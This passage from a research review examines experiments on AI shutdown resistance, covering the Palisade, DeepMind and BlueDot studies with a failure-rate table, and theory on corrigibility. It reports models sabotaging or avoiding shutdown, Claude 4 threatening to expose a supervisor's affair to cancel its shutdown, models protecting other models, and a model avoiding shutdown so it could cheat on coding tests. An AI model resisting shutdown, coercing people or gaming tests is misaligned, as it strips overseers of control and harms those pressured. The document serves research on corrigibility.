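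A team at Google DeepMind thought the original instructions were the problem. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times. When the model asked for a third task, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. The model made that request immediately in only 7 per cent of runs. The other 93 per cent were not all sabotage. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, but the DeepMind team also counted a run as a failure if the model tried to submit its answers early, saved its work or merely looked at the shutdown script.

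Telling the model in advance to accept the shutdown raised immediate compliance to 84 per cent. In the remaining runs, the model's written reasoning always mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress. The team therefore rewrote the instruction to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should accept it by continuing to request tasks. Compliance rose to 100 per cent, and stayed there even when the team told the model that a newer one would replace it after the machine had been wiped. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, across more than 500 runs.

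A control experiment removed the conflict by sending the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time. The team concluded that the environment had too many confounding factors to show a drive for self-preservation. It interpreted the results as a warning about accidents, in which an agent with ambiguous instructions causes harm that neither it nor its user intended. Gemini's reasoning also often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This happened in 33 per cent of failed runs without the advance instruction and 89 per cent of failed runs with it.

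These results are strong for the three models tested, but a model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. The team acknowledged that resistance might reappear in a modified environment. It also did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most in Palisade's experiments.

In a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers training in AI safety, a participant repeated both experiments on o4-mini. When run with Palisade's code and told to accept the shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs. Palisade had found 23.4 per cent in 1,000 runs. The participant attributed the difference to the small sample, which may be right, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 8 to 22 per cent and 20.9 to 26.1 per cent, barely overlap. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, the model never resisted in another 100 runs.

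| Model | Instruction about shutdown | Failure rate | What counted as failure | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | none | 88–95% | answering later questions | Thorstad |
| Grok 4 | comply | 72% | answering later questions | Thorstad |
| Grok 4 | comply, above any other instruction | 2% | answering later questions | Thorstad |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 93% | any other immediate action | Google DeepMind |
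| Gemini 2.5 Pro | comply | 16% | any other immediate action | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | comply, above any other instruction | 0% | any other immediate action | Google DeepMind |
| o4-mini | comply | about 15% | sabotage | BlueDot |
| o4-mini | comply, above any other instruction | 0% | sabotage | BlueDot |

In Palisade's later tests, models resisted shutdown more often if a message told them that they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. Threatening models with replacement had no such effect in DeepMind's tests, but those models were already complying in every run, and a mild preference for survival may be visible only where the instructions leave some doubt. The team conceded that both sets of results did not rule out such a preference.

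Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions how far the finding extends. The test used a single task that involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance after clarification came from one model out of thirteen. He thinks the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The other prominent experiment was Anthropic's. Its researchers let Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this work, which covered 16 models, and one other study, and rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. It notes that the scenario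 made a harmful act the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the result may show problem-solving under pressure. Neither study tested for slower kinds of self-preservation, such as concealing abilities or gathering resources, the second of which is close to the subject of Turner's theorems.

More tests have followed. Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers had found that models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew that others existed. The researchers thought the models might be imitating human protectiveness in their training data. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* describes an attempt to make a very small model more accepting of shutdown by altering its internal activations, and cautions that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a motive.

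### Whether the theorems came back with the question

Renewed interest in shutdown did not lead experimenters back to the counted papers. The DeepMind post mentions none of them, although the company had employed several of their authors. Yet the path test in *Agent Incentives* fits the experiment closely. In the diagram of the original environment, a path runs from the model's action through the shutdown script to the submitted answers, so an incentive to interfere is possible. In the control, the answers are submitted before the shutdown, so there is no such path, and every model complied. The test could not have predicted the intermediate result of 84 per cent, because it shows only whether an incentive is possible and because language models need not be optimal. However, it could have suggested the control experiment in advance.

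The comments under the post show why researchers managed without formal theory. One reader objected that the model's reasoning was itself instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as staying on. He argued that the reasoning included the fact that a shutdown would prevent the model from finishing, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this. A member of the DeepMind team saw evidence only of narrow reasoning about shutdown interrupting a particular task, not of a general disposition to self-preservation. The reader answered that the narrow reasoning was exactly the worry, since an agent that thinks harder will find it applies to more tasks. He also thought the basic argument was so simple that he could not see why anyone had ever been very unsure of it. They could have this dispute without a theorem, and the theorems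 would not have settled it, because it was about what training does to a particular kind of model.

Philosophers have been more willing to use the formal results. Thorstad cites both of Turner's counted papers in his work on power-seeking, and he discusses the shutdown theorems again in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. There he mentions Turner's papers as the basis for Krakovna and Kramar's result, but he criticizes in detail only that result and a theorem by Elliott Thornley, who won the 2023 shutdown contest. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed.

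According to Thorstad, this may describe Palisade's original condition well, since nobody had asked the models to comply, but he argues that it does not cover an agent that has been asked. His dog, for example, likes to eat foul things off the pavement but drops them when told to. A person who asks an agent to stop also probably has a reason, and an agent that cares about the outcome should take that into account. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* waits for its human for the same reason.

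Language models also expose a weakness in Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training doesn't limit an agent's values for situations it has never met. In Thorstad's example, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, because it has learned about theft in general. Current models do transfer much of what they learn in this way. This is a fair objection to the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. It doesn't guarantee that models transfer the right lesson about shutdown, and Grok 4's behaviour after a plain request to comply suggests that some do not.

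Meanwhile, formal work has continued and has started to use language models. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to transform a goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates and shutdown. One experiment uses a gridworld, a small simulated maze, adapted from a 2017 set of safety problems. In another, a language model writes code that has to pass a series of tests, and the experimenters describe the transformed goal in the prompt. The model had been trying to avoid shutdown so that it could cheat on the tests, and it stopped when given this prompt.

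Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in gridworlds on Thornley's proposal that an agent should have no preference between histories of different lengths. The agents learn to choose at random how long the game lasts and to collect as many coins as they can in that time. This removes a reason to resist shutdown, but the agents sometimes give up coins that an ordinary agent would earn by extending the game. Nayebi builds on a newer version of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues (2025), in which the person and the machine may each see only part of the situation.

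These projects start from the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper, the off-switch game or Thornley's theorems more often than from the nine counted papers. The experimental literature draws on some of the same early work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, cites Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption and a 2016 paper on death in idealised agents that Everitt co-wrote before he began the diagram work. Researchers who test shutdown on language models can evidently find older theory when they look for it. To learn whether they also cite the theory of 2018 to 2022, someone would have to check their reference lists one at a time, and enough tests have been published since 2025 to make that count worthwhile.
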